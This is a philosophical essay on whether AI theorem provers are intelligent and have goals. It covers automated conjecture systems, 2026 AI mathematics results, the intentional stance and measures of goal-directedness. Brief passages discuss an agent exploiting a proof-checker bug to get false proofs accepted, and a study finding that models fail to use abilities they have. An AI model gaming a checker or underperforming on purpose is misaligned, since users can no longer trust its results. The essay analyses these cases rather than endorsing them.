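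This suggests the weaker and much more plausible premise that an intelligent problem solver must be able to judge, at least within its subject, which results matter for what it is doing, and must let that judgement guide its work. Hardy easily meets this requirement, and so does a schoolgirl at a mathematical olympiad who can tell which lemma will help her prove a theorem, though she may know of no use for the theorem beyond winning a medal. Requiring her to know which *open problems* matter would be too strict, since that knowledge distinguishes a good researcher from a good solver, and she could be brilliant without having heard of any open problems.

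Some people do want to define intelligence as knowing what a theorem is for. Kucharski, in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, argues that people still have to choose what they want to know and what to do with the knowledge. A reader's comment under the essay adds that intelligence lies less in answers than in taste for questions. This definition has the schoolgirl problem, but taste in questions is a valuable ability that a solver may lack.

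### Choosing what is worth proving

In *Science and Method* (1908), Poincaré wrote that mathematical invention is "discernment, choice". Anyone can combine known facts in new ways, he pointed out, but nearly all the combinations are worthless. He believed that the mind tries out combinations unconsciously and that a feeling for beauty lets only the promising ones into consciousness. He thought the most fruitful combinations often join facts from distant fields.

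Language models have become good at this last kind of choice, at least when somebody else supplies the problem. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first thoughts on the October release. In it, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. The trick appeared in the solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions deeply creative.

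Choosing the problem is harder to automate, though people have been trying since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 dissertation at Stanford, looked for interesting concepts and conjectures but did not prove them. It started with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 hand-written rules of thumb. Each concept had a score for its worth, and each possible task had a score that depended on the reasons for doing it. AM always took the task with the highest score.

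Any mathematician would recognise the kind of rules AM used. One was to look at extreme cases, so when AM had arrived at the idea of a number's divisors, it looked for numbers with very few of them. Those with exactly two divisors are the primes, and those with exactly three are the squares of primes, such as 9, whose divisors are 1, 3 and 9. A regularity like that raised a concept's score. AM went on to conjecture that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way and, as Christian Goldbach had proposed in the eighteenth century, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

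Critics questioned whether AM's apparent taste was its own or Lenat's. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna found that Lenat's descriptions did not always match what the program did, and that some rules seemed to exist for the sake of one particular discovery. That same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of AM's success to Lisp, the language in which its concepts were written as short programs. The basic ideas of mathematics have such short definitions in Lisp that a small change to one often produces another meaningful one. As the definitions got longer, most changes produced nothing meaningful, and AM stopped making discoveries. Its scores had worked well mainly where good concepts were common.

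Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, used a less ambitious measure. It conjectured inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points and lines, and kept a new one only if it gave a sharper bound than all the earlier ones for at least one graph in its collection. This rule tested only whether a conjecture added information, not whether it was beautiful, but that was enough to interest mathematicians, including Erdős, in proving or refuting the program's conjectures.

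More recent systems learn what to look for. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Poesia, Broman and colleagues gave a program only axioms and trained it to pose conjectures it could prove only with difficulty. The conjectures became harder over time, and the program also got better at proving theorems written by people, which it had not trained on. But difficulty is a poor measure of how interesting a theorem is. For example, the product of two fifty-digit numbers is hard to work out by hand, but few people want to know it.

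Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues studied how a machine could judge which concepts are interesting in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). A language model wrote small programs that scored concepts, and the researchers' method kept and varied the programs whose scores led a search to more of the known concepts of elementary number theory and finite fields. The resulting programs did notably better than handwritten ones. Since the target was a list of concepts that mathematicians already valued, the result shows that a machine can learn human taste in well-explored areas of mathematics, but not how well it would do in others.

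Large models seem to have learned some of this taste from their training text. *A Matter of Interest* (2025), by Mishra, Machino and colleagues, compared models' ratings of mathematical problems with people's. The models' ratings broadly matched people's on which problems were interesting, but they did not vary as people's do, and the models' reasons matched people's only weakly. By October 2026 there was an AI-made ranking of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Leech and colleagues use it to measure OpenAI's release, which contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500.

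### Why correct proofs are not the whole aim

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in topology, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the aim of mathematics is not just to accumulate correct proofs. He thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that theorems are only part of the answer. If correct proofs were the only aim, mathematicians would not need to know which ones matter.

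Thurston had learned this from an early success. In the 1970s he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advisers were telling students to avoid it, though plenty of questions remained. His papers gave results without explaining the thinking behind them, and outsiders concluded that he would soon leave little to prove. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to teach people how he thought and published fewer proofs, and the subject flourished.

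Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if someone can translate it into a formal system, and they say it has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles that proofs play in mathematical practice.

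Correctness isn't sufficient to make mathematics valuable. A program that lists every formal proof produces only correct proofs, and nearly all of them are of no interest to anyone. Correctness isn't always necessary either, since Poincaré's work founding modern topology contained productive mistakes. In 1900 he asserted that an algebraic description of holes was enough to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. Four years later he found a space that fitted the description but was not a sphere. The question he asked instead became the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for the next century.

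Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that "the mere generation of correct proofs is not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics." This seems too strong. Mathematicians have spent decades proving theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and a proof of the hypothesis, even one nobody understood, would make all of these theorems unconditional. Weatherall and Wolfson could answer that the proof would have this effect only because people had built so much on the hypothesis, and that a proof of a randomly chosen statement would do nothing. That is a good answer, but it attributes the value to the choice of statement and doesn't show that a proof nobody understands contributes nothing.

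They also discuss an older thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, who in 1999 imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, because people invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Unlike the oracle, AI provers return proofs, and a proof can contain a method. The 199-page quasi-Riemann paper, for example, includes a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes. Judging from classical provers, Rav believed that theorem provers by their nature could not have new ideas. The mathematicians who studied the unit distance disproof mostly thought otherwise, and according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof has already inspired further work.

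Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, divide what mathematicians do into four overlapping dimensions:

- *Knowledge* is the stock of results, with the arguments that support them.
- *Understanding* is a grasp of how the ideas in some body of mathematics hang together, clear enough that one can question it.
- *Making sense* means fitting new knowledge into the wider landscape, which may have to change to make room. After Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai described a geometry in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines fails, mathematicians had to revise their idea of what geometry was.
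- *Figuring out* means finding the concepts and questions that make a confused situation intelligible in the first place. Robert Langlands did this in a seventeen-page handwritten letter to André Weil, which started a research programme that still continues.

They think AI has shown considerable promise with knowledge and less with the rest. They borrow the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea that a mathematical practice includes a language, a set of important questions and standards for good work, as well as accepted statements. They say AI has so far added to the accepted statements without comparable changes to the other parts. They sum up the complaint about the October release as "Where are the conjectures?"

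The complaint is weak evidence about what the model can do. OpenAI gave the model problems and wanted solutions, and a student who hands in only answers to an exam has not shown that she can't ask questions. The complaint better describes what mathematicians received. Hadari and Koberda themselves expect the situation to change, and they see no reason why AI should stop at producing knowledge.

### A by-product of the Riemann hypothesis

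A case from August 2026 is more informative, because the model produced a result that nobody had asked for. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, a staff member who was not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement like "keep going".

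Claude did not prove the hypothesis that time, but it did improve a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the middle line, and Claude raised this to 67.2% by combining two recent lines of work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. As Anthropic describes the argument, zeros on the line contribute positive parts to a certain mathematical object and zeros off the line contribute negative ones, and Claude found an inequality that uses only totals and totals of squares. A simple inequality of this kind works for ordinary numbers. The numbers 3, 2, 2 and −1 add up to 6, and their squares add up to 18. Dividing 6² by 18 gives 2, so we can tell from the two totals alone that at least two of the numbers are positive.

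James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem had required a real new idea and that the solution seemed to contain one. He also said there was no path from such methods to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a bound of 100% would not prove it, because 100% of an infinite collection can leave exceptions. For instance, the share of whole numbers that are perfect squares shrinks towards zero as one counts higher, yet there are infinitely many squares.

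Claude's next steps bear on whether it knew what the result was for. It searched for counterexamples, had some of its copies prove the result again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found it. It offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. EQP and Otter had no way to mark any of their results as worth a mathematician's time.

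So Claude could tell a failed attempt at one problem from a success at another, and it acted on the difference. This satisfies the weaker premise about as well as a single case can. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took it as further evidence that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". But the importance of this result was easy to recognise, because the share of zeros on the line is a famous quantity with a published record to compare against. Claude judged its result by a standard that number theorists had set, as most human researchers also do most of the time.

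The bound soon stopped being useful, at least as a statement, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November showed that all of those zeros lie on the critical line. What a theorem is for depends on what else people know, so nobody can settle it permanently from the theorem alone.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

After the October release, mathematicians again had to judge importance, now on a much larger scale. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, though the quasi-Riemann result did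 not come from the standard procedure and presumably took far more.

Some mathematicians quickly judged how important the results were. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one proof would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for a human, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, looked through the list for that field and found almost all of its major open problems there. Others on Wu's social media feeds still insisted that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important.

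Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, told Proofs and Prompts that the write-ups seemed to vary wildly in quality and that checking and digesting them would take months. He compared their release to a tsunami. Open problems, he wrote, are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and "the value they have is the value we have given them." He feared that using them up all at once would damage the community that depends on them. Thurston, working alone and at human speed, had already caused mathematicians to abandon a field by proving correct theorems in it.

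Wilton is probably right about where much of the value comes from, but a machine can still learn about it. A new graduate student did not give the problems their value either. She learns what her field cares about from papers and conversation, and a language model has been trained on the papers. It is harder to answer Nicholas Williams's point that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be, because nobody can look that up.

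Some results in the release were used in others. Four papers cite the quasi-Riemann result, and another example is a proof about equations with fractional solutions. David Hilbert asked in 1900 for a method that decides whether an equation has solutions in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. The new paper proves the same for fractions, and Leech and colleagues note that it relies on two other new results from the release. So the system that produced the papers could use its own theorems in later proofs.

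Explaining and organising the results fell largely to people. Hadari and Koberda describe how mathematicians responded almost by instinct with seminars, expositions and attempts to generalise. They grant that many manuscripts contain sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections, but there were far more manuscripts than anyone could absorb. OpenAI promised to fund workshops on understanding the major results. Park proposes paid residencies at mathematical institutes with the same aim, which would produce explanations rather than papers.

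The release gives little evidence about whether the model could have done this sorting itself, because OpenAI published no ranking of the results by the model. A fair test would be to have the model rank all 372 results, with reasons, before mathematicians had commented on them, and then compare its ranking with which results people were still using ten years later.

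## Whether being useful implies having goals

The usefulness of a prover's results does not by itself show whether the prover has goals. Perhaps a useful prover must have goals, since results are always useful for some purpose. Or perhaps, as in the argument against provers, the purpose belongs to the researchers and the prover has none.

### What follows from usefulness

One can define usefulness in terms of goals:

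Something is useful if and only if it promotes a goal that some agent has.

If a proof is useful, somebody has a goal, but the definition doesn't specify who. A hammer is useful because a carpenter wants to drive in nails, even though the hammer has no goals. To conclude that a useful prover has goals, one would have to assume that whatever is useful is also what has the goal, and the hammer is a counterexample.

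Being useful doesn't imply having no goals, either. A carpenter's apprentice serves the carpenter's goals, much as a hammer does, but she also has goals of her own, such as getting home by six. So a prover could serve the researchers' goals and still have its own.

The definition also leaves out a common use of "useful" in mathematics. In Otter's proof that ab = ba, the fact that cb = a was useful for reaching the contradiction, and would have been even if nobody had wanted the theorem. Usefulness for a result is a relation between two statements. Somebody has to want the result only when we call something useful without saying what it is useful for.

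A stronger argument concerns recognising usefulness:

1. To recognise that X is useful for G, a system must represent G.
2. To find a long proof, a system must recognise which lemmas are useful for it.
3. So a system that finds long proofs represents a goal.

"Recognise" here has to mean more than sorting correctly, because a program that counts how often later proofs rely on each theorem will pick out useful theorems without representing any goal. Line 2 is false of the program that lists every possible proof, but it is plausible for any prover that has to finish in a reasonable time. If the argument works, it supports the view that provers have goals, at least in the thin sense of representing something they have yet to reach.

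Recognising that something is useful for a goal does not seem to require caring about that goal. A chess player constantly works out which squares would be useful to her opponent, even though she hopes he never gets them. Caring does explain why people bother to look for useful things.

### Four things called a goal

People who disagree about whether a prover has a goal often mean different things by the word. It has at least four meanings in this context:

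- The *goal formula* is the statement that the input marks as the one to prove.
- The *search target* is the condition that ends the search in success.
- An *assigned task* is something that a user has asked the system to do.
- An *unasked aim* is something that the system would pursue if nobody had asked.

A classical prover's goal formula, if it has one, is usually different from its search target. In Prover9, the user types the theorem into a list called "goals", but the program always searches for the empty clause. The label "goals" marks which formulas to negate, and McCune could have chosen a different name without changing any proof.

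It is a stretch to say that a classical prover has an assigned task. Its user has a purpose in running it, but nothing in the program represents a user or a request. It has no aims of its own either, because it runs only when somebody starts it and stops when the search ends.

An agent that works for days on a proof has more in the way of goals than a prover such as Otter. In Claude's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Jarred Sumner assigned the task in plain English. Claude chose its own search targets and changed them as ideas failed, whereas Otter's target never changes. Claude also came back with a theorem that Sumner hadn't asked for, which looks a little like having an aim of its own, although it found the theorem while doing what he had asked.

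In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each with the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each run had ten cycles, and the agent ended each one by writing a note to itself for the next. In seven of the 18 runs the agent set itself a project, in four it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in seven it philosophised about its own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in every run, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in every run.

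One of the o3 runs resembled a small piece of research. The agent started from how ants find routes by following scent trails, and proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to repel simulated ants from bad routes. It wrote an algorithm, analysed a toy case with two paths and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it checked the code by hand and found four bugs.

These runs are some evidence that the agents had aims nobody had given them, since no one had mentioned ants. But the instructions told the agents that they were designed "for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so exploring was arguably their task. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and the design of the models. The aims could still be real, since a person's interests also have causes. A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody interrupted the agents or offered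 them something else to do, so the runs don't show how firmly they held to their projects.

### Borrowed goals

Even a hammer has borrowed goals, since it serves what the carpenter wants, so it matters what the borrower does with them. Nothing in a hammer depends on what the carpenter is building. Sumner gave Claude one goal, and Claude derived many others from it that he had never mentioned, such as finding out whether its result was new. Claude had these smaller goals only because of the large one, but no person chose them.

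People often borrow goals. A translator may not care about the contract she is translating, and a doctoral student often gets her problem from her supervisor. Nobody thinks the student less intelligent for that. Unlike Claude, she has other goals, such as a career, that explain why she took the problem on. Claude took its problem on because Anthropic had trained it to be helpful, so its goal of being helpful also came from someone else.

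Richard Sutton, a severe critic of language models, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding good results. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models have no goals. Patel suggested that their goal was to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton replied that this wasn't a goal, because predicting a token doesn't influence it. When Patel brought up the models that had won gold medals at the mathematical olympiad, Sutton said that mathematics was different, because there the models "are in some way given that goal to find the proof".

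A critic who stresses that a theorem prover's goal is borrowed concedes a lot, because the critic has already accepted that the prover has a goal in some sense. Being given a goal is one of the ordinary ways of getting one. The remaining dispute is whether a borrowed goal is enough for intelligence.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's way of deciding whether something has goals doesn't require finding wants inside it. One can predict a system's behavior from its physical make-up, which he called the physical stance, or by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) roughly puts it, there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent; there is only how well it works to model the system as one.

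Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are equally simple descriptions. A goal is the more useful description of the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, while the network's mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

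Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two explanations of its path. On the "device" explanation, each move depends only on the last move and on what is directly in front of the triangle. On the "agent" explanation, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

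P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative logarithm of the path's probability was 11.31 on the agent explanation and 18.16 on the device explanation. A lower number means a more probable path. The difference of 6.85 means that the path was about 940 times as probable (e^6.85) on the agent explanation, which gives a probability of about 99.9% that the triangle was an agent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the values were 37.48 for the agent explanation and 18.01 for the device explanation, which favours the device by more than 200 million to one. A path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent's.

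The result depends on which goals the observer considers. If "wants to run in circles" had been on the list, the circling triangle might have passed as an agent. In the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one reader offered a program that outputs A, then B, then A again for ever as an example of something that maximises nothing. Another replied that it perfectly maximises the amount of alternation between A and B. If goals like that count, everything has a goal. The usual remedy is to treat complicated goals as less likely in advance, so that a goal which merely restates the behaviour does not explain it.

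Some theorists accept this looseness. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) studies what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, an approach on which even thermostats deserve study, and leaves open whether a "true" agent needs anything more. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and doubts that agents can be told apart from everything else, even in principle.

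The intentional stance does little to help predict what Otter will do. Someone who knows its rules can work out every clause it will derive, while knowing that it is looking for a contradiction predicts only the last one. A user who just wants the theorem may still find it convenient to think of Otter as trying to prove it. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, a summary of a 2020 paper by Sutton, makes the same point about a thermostat, which the person who sets it can treat as having a goal and the person who repairs it can treat as a mechanism. Claude is much more like AlphaGo. Nobody can predict its next step from its billions of parameters, but someone who assumes it is trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis can predict that it will drop ideas that fail and check a result that seems too good.

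### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (2022) gives a different test, by which a system is trying to influence something only if it would adapt its behaviour if its actions had other effects. This separates goals from side effects. A lamp warms the room, but it isn't trying to, because it would shine in the same way if light gave off no heat.

If a faulty computer deleted each of Otter's proofs before anyone could read it, Otter would run exactly as before, so it isn't trying to inform its user. There is slightly more evidence that it has the goal of reaching the empty clause, because when given different axioms, it derives different clauses and may still get there. If an agent like Claude learned that its files were disappearing, it would presumably save them somewhere else or tell the user. That would be evidence that it had the goal of getting the proof to someone, as well as finding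 it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can be objective. They criticize a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a mouse in a maze has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that assuming this goal predicts its moves. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good as anything else, and a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that doesn't. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every path reaches the black hole equally well.

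Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection is that behavior doesn't settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the same run is consistent with all three. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

A prover's behaviour can also fit several different goals. An agent writing in Lean might aim at a true theorem, at a file that Lean accepts, or at a satisfied user, and in ordinary work all three lead to the same behaviour. But if there were a bug in the kernel that let the agent "prove" anything, an agent aiming at acceptance would exploit it, while one aiming at a true theorem would report it and carry on. The choice between these descriptions therefore isn't arbitrary. No single run can settle it, but a tester can look for situations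 where different goals would lead to different behaviour.

### Measurements of language models

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to measure only the second. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

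(actual result − result of random actions) / (result with full use of abilities − result of random actions)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error, so working carefully meant measuring each block several times. Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 by making full use of the skill it has.

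Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one. Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

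Students sometimes don't check their work even though they know they should, and we don't conclude that they have no goals. A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they were tested only on tasks with blocks. Claude doesn't seem to have shown the same lack of effort in its long attempt on the Riemann hypothesis.

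Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on recognising usefulness in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square in a maze. In one version, the model had to collect a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

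The model mostly treated the key as useful only when it was, but it still had some tendency to collect useless keys. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. One explanation is that the model learned from text in which keys nearly always matter.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read particular facts from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. After the model had reasoned in writing, the map was harder to recover and the next move was easier. The model's moves broadly agreed with these maps and plans, as one would expect if it represented its goal and acted on it, although being able to read a fact from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. The goal was given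 in the model's instructions, so the study doesn't address whether a model has goals that nobody gave it.

### Definitions that require goals

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals" in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). Sutton quotes this with approval and adds that a thing without goals is "just a behaving system". But McCarthy's definition requires only an *ability* to achieve goals, and doesn't specify whose goals. A locksmith who doesn't want to open any doors today can still open them.

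Sutton's position is also hard to reconcile with an essay he wrote in 2016. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton drew on Dennett to argue that a system has a goal when seeing it that way helps an observer understand it. By that standard, a language model working on a proof has a goal, because its user can hardly understand it in any other way.

Yudkowsky distrusts the word "goal". In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he calls a goal "a mentalistic object" that makes people imagine an agent full of wanting. He prefers to speak of an optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Human intelligence does this, and so does natural selection, which has no mind. Another example is an imaginary device in a story he was writing, which forces a chosen outcome by a purely physical effect. A prover easily qualifies as an optimization process on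 this account, since very few strings of symbols are proofs and it reliably produces one. But a critic of provers could reasonably say that a notion broad enough to include natural selection no longer describes intelligence.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later divided the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and steering means bringing about a chosen outcome. The chess program Stockfish, for example, steers games towards checkmate better than any person. Minds that predict very well will tend to agree because they are predicting the same reality, but minds that steer very well may pursue opposite outcomes, as opposing generals do. We therefore can't infer from skill at steering where the goal came from,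 and a goal taken from someone else serves as well as any other.

### Power, luck and procedure

If intelligence is success at achieving goals, rich and powerful people should be the most intelligent. Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, until someone pointed out that this made Donald Trump a candidate for the most intelligent person alive (*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, 2026). Patel adds that the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate.

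A reader replied to Patel that a brilliant physicist may be an idiot about social matters, so part of what looks like mere power is another kind of intelligence. That is probably true of some politicians, but it doesn't explain why a president achieves more the day after the inauguration than the day before. McCarthy's definition deals with this better because it counts only the computational part of a person's ability, which excludes an army. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the problem by comparing agents in the same environments, so comparing Stalin with Trevithick would require giving them the same job.

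An automated theorem prover's success depends partly on its computing resources. A system that can run dozens of copies of itself can achieve more, much as a man can when he commands an army. Having that computing power doesn't prove that the system is intelligent, although how it uses the power might.

In *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Xin Guan gives another argument against linking goals to intelligence. Instrumental rationality means acting in ways that serve one's ends, and Guan observes that many AI theorists define AI as a machine that performs well for *our* ends, because we want it to be useful. But performing well does not require intelligence. A homeowner may get rich because prices in the neighbourhood rise, and a student may solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure.

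The homeowner was lucky, and McCarthy's definition already excludes luck. The student is a harder case, because following a procedure is computation and she achieves her goal. EQP similarly proved an important theorem by following McCune's procedure. Most people would want to know how the student copes when the procedure fails. Guan proposes that intelligence arises from a network of motivations that generate one another and from the ability to adapt. This excludes the student, but perhaps for the wrong reason, since we would call her intelligent if she learned to handle unfamiliar problems, whether or not her motivations had changed.

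### The forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, separates goals from intelligence. On his blog, Windows on Theory, he compares a language model to a forklift, which supplies strength but is useless without a driver. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adapt it to follow instructions. In 2023 Barak estimated that the first stage took more than 99.9% of the computing. He argued that it gives the model nearly all its intelligence but no goals, and that the second stage supplies the direction. "Intelligence and usefulness are not the same thing", he wrote, since the second stage can make a model far more useful without making it much more intelligent.

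This view is awkward for both sides of the argument about provers because it implies that the model at the core of a prover has no goals but also doesn't need them to be intelligent. In Barak's picture, the driver is mainly the second stage of training, which is part of the finished system, so it doesn't have to be a person.

The estimate is old, and developers have since put much more computing into training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Such training rewards a model for reaching a result, which makes it harder to attribute the intelligence to one stage and the goals to another. Barak did consider models that learn from their own output, and saw no inherent reason they couldn't become arbitrarily intelligent and still have no goals.

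Alona Fyshe (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, considers the suggestion that anything trained has the goal of reducing its errors. She points out that a simple regression model, such as a line fitted through some points, would then have a goal. She does not include goals in her minimum requirements for intelligence, which are memory, learning, generalisation and adaptability.

### An oracle that wants nothing

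A hypothetical oracle answers every question correctly and wants nothing. It can give a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis and explain which open problems deserve attention and why. It does nothing between questions and does not mind being switched off.

Sutton would have to say that the oracle isn't intelligent, and so would Guan, because it has no motivations to adapt. Barak would see it as a tool, like an extremely capable forklift. Under McCarthy's definition, the answer depends on whether the goals of the people asking count. Oddly, the oracle would fail Fyshe's list because it already knows everything and so can't learn. It is also the reverse of Patel's Stalin, because it has every intellectual ability and no power.

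Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts. They say good predictions take work, such as designing an experiment and changing the plan when its magnets turn out to be too weak. They consider even choosing what to think about next a kind of steering.

At least in mathematics, doing useful work does seem to require goals. An oracle that had to find its proofs would need to choose lemmas and try to prove them, so it would have search targets while it was answering. It could do without them only by looking up the answers in an impossibly large table or by trying every possible proof. But it could pursue a lemma without wanting anything beyond it. It might work on one for an hour and be indifferent to whether anybody read the result.

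A definition of intelligence that also required having goals of one's own would be too strict. Suppose a brain injury left a mathematician with no wishes. She never starts a conversation or picks up a book, but when a colleague asks her about a problem, she thinks it over and solves it as well as she ever did. Her friends would worry about her, but they would keep bringing her their hardest problems and would not think she had stopped being intelligent.

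## Whether the intelligence belongs to the machine or to its makers

A prover may borrow its intelligence from people, as well as its goals. When an actor delivers a witty line, the wit is the playwright's, and the line is little evidence of the actor's own wit. If provers are like actors, a brilliant proof is evidence of intelligence in someone who designed, trained or directed the system, not in the system itself.

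### The argument for the makers

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. Halpern, a critic of artificial intelligence, quotes her in The American Scholar as writing that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Elsewhere in the notes she suggested that it might still compose elaborate music, if somebody could put the rules of harmony into a form it could use.

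By the 1960s many people took this view of computers for granted. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, allowed that a computer can compare, assess and judge, but added that its conclusions follow logically from the program and data fed into it. Getting from there to a claim about intelligence takes a further premise, which people seldom state:

1. Whatever a program does follows from what people put into it.
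2. What follows from an input belongs to whoever supplied the input.
3. So whatever a program does, including anything intelligent, belongs to the people who supplied its input.

Halpern defends the conclusion for modern computers. Somebody works out an algorithm, and the computer then carries out that "canned" thought as often as we like. He compares people who credit the computer with thinking to city children who suppose that food originates at the supermarket. He thinks speed helps to fool us, because a computer's trivial steps go by too fast to follow and so look like thought, just as the still pictures in a film look like movement.

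The comparison with film is less helpful than it seems, because the steps a single neuron carries out in a brain are trivial too.

### What follows from the input

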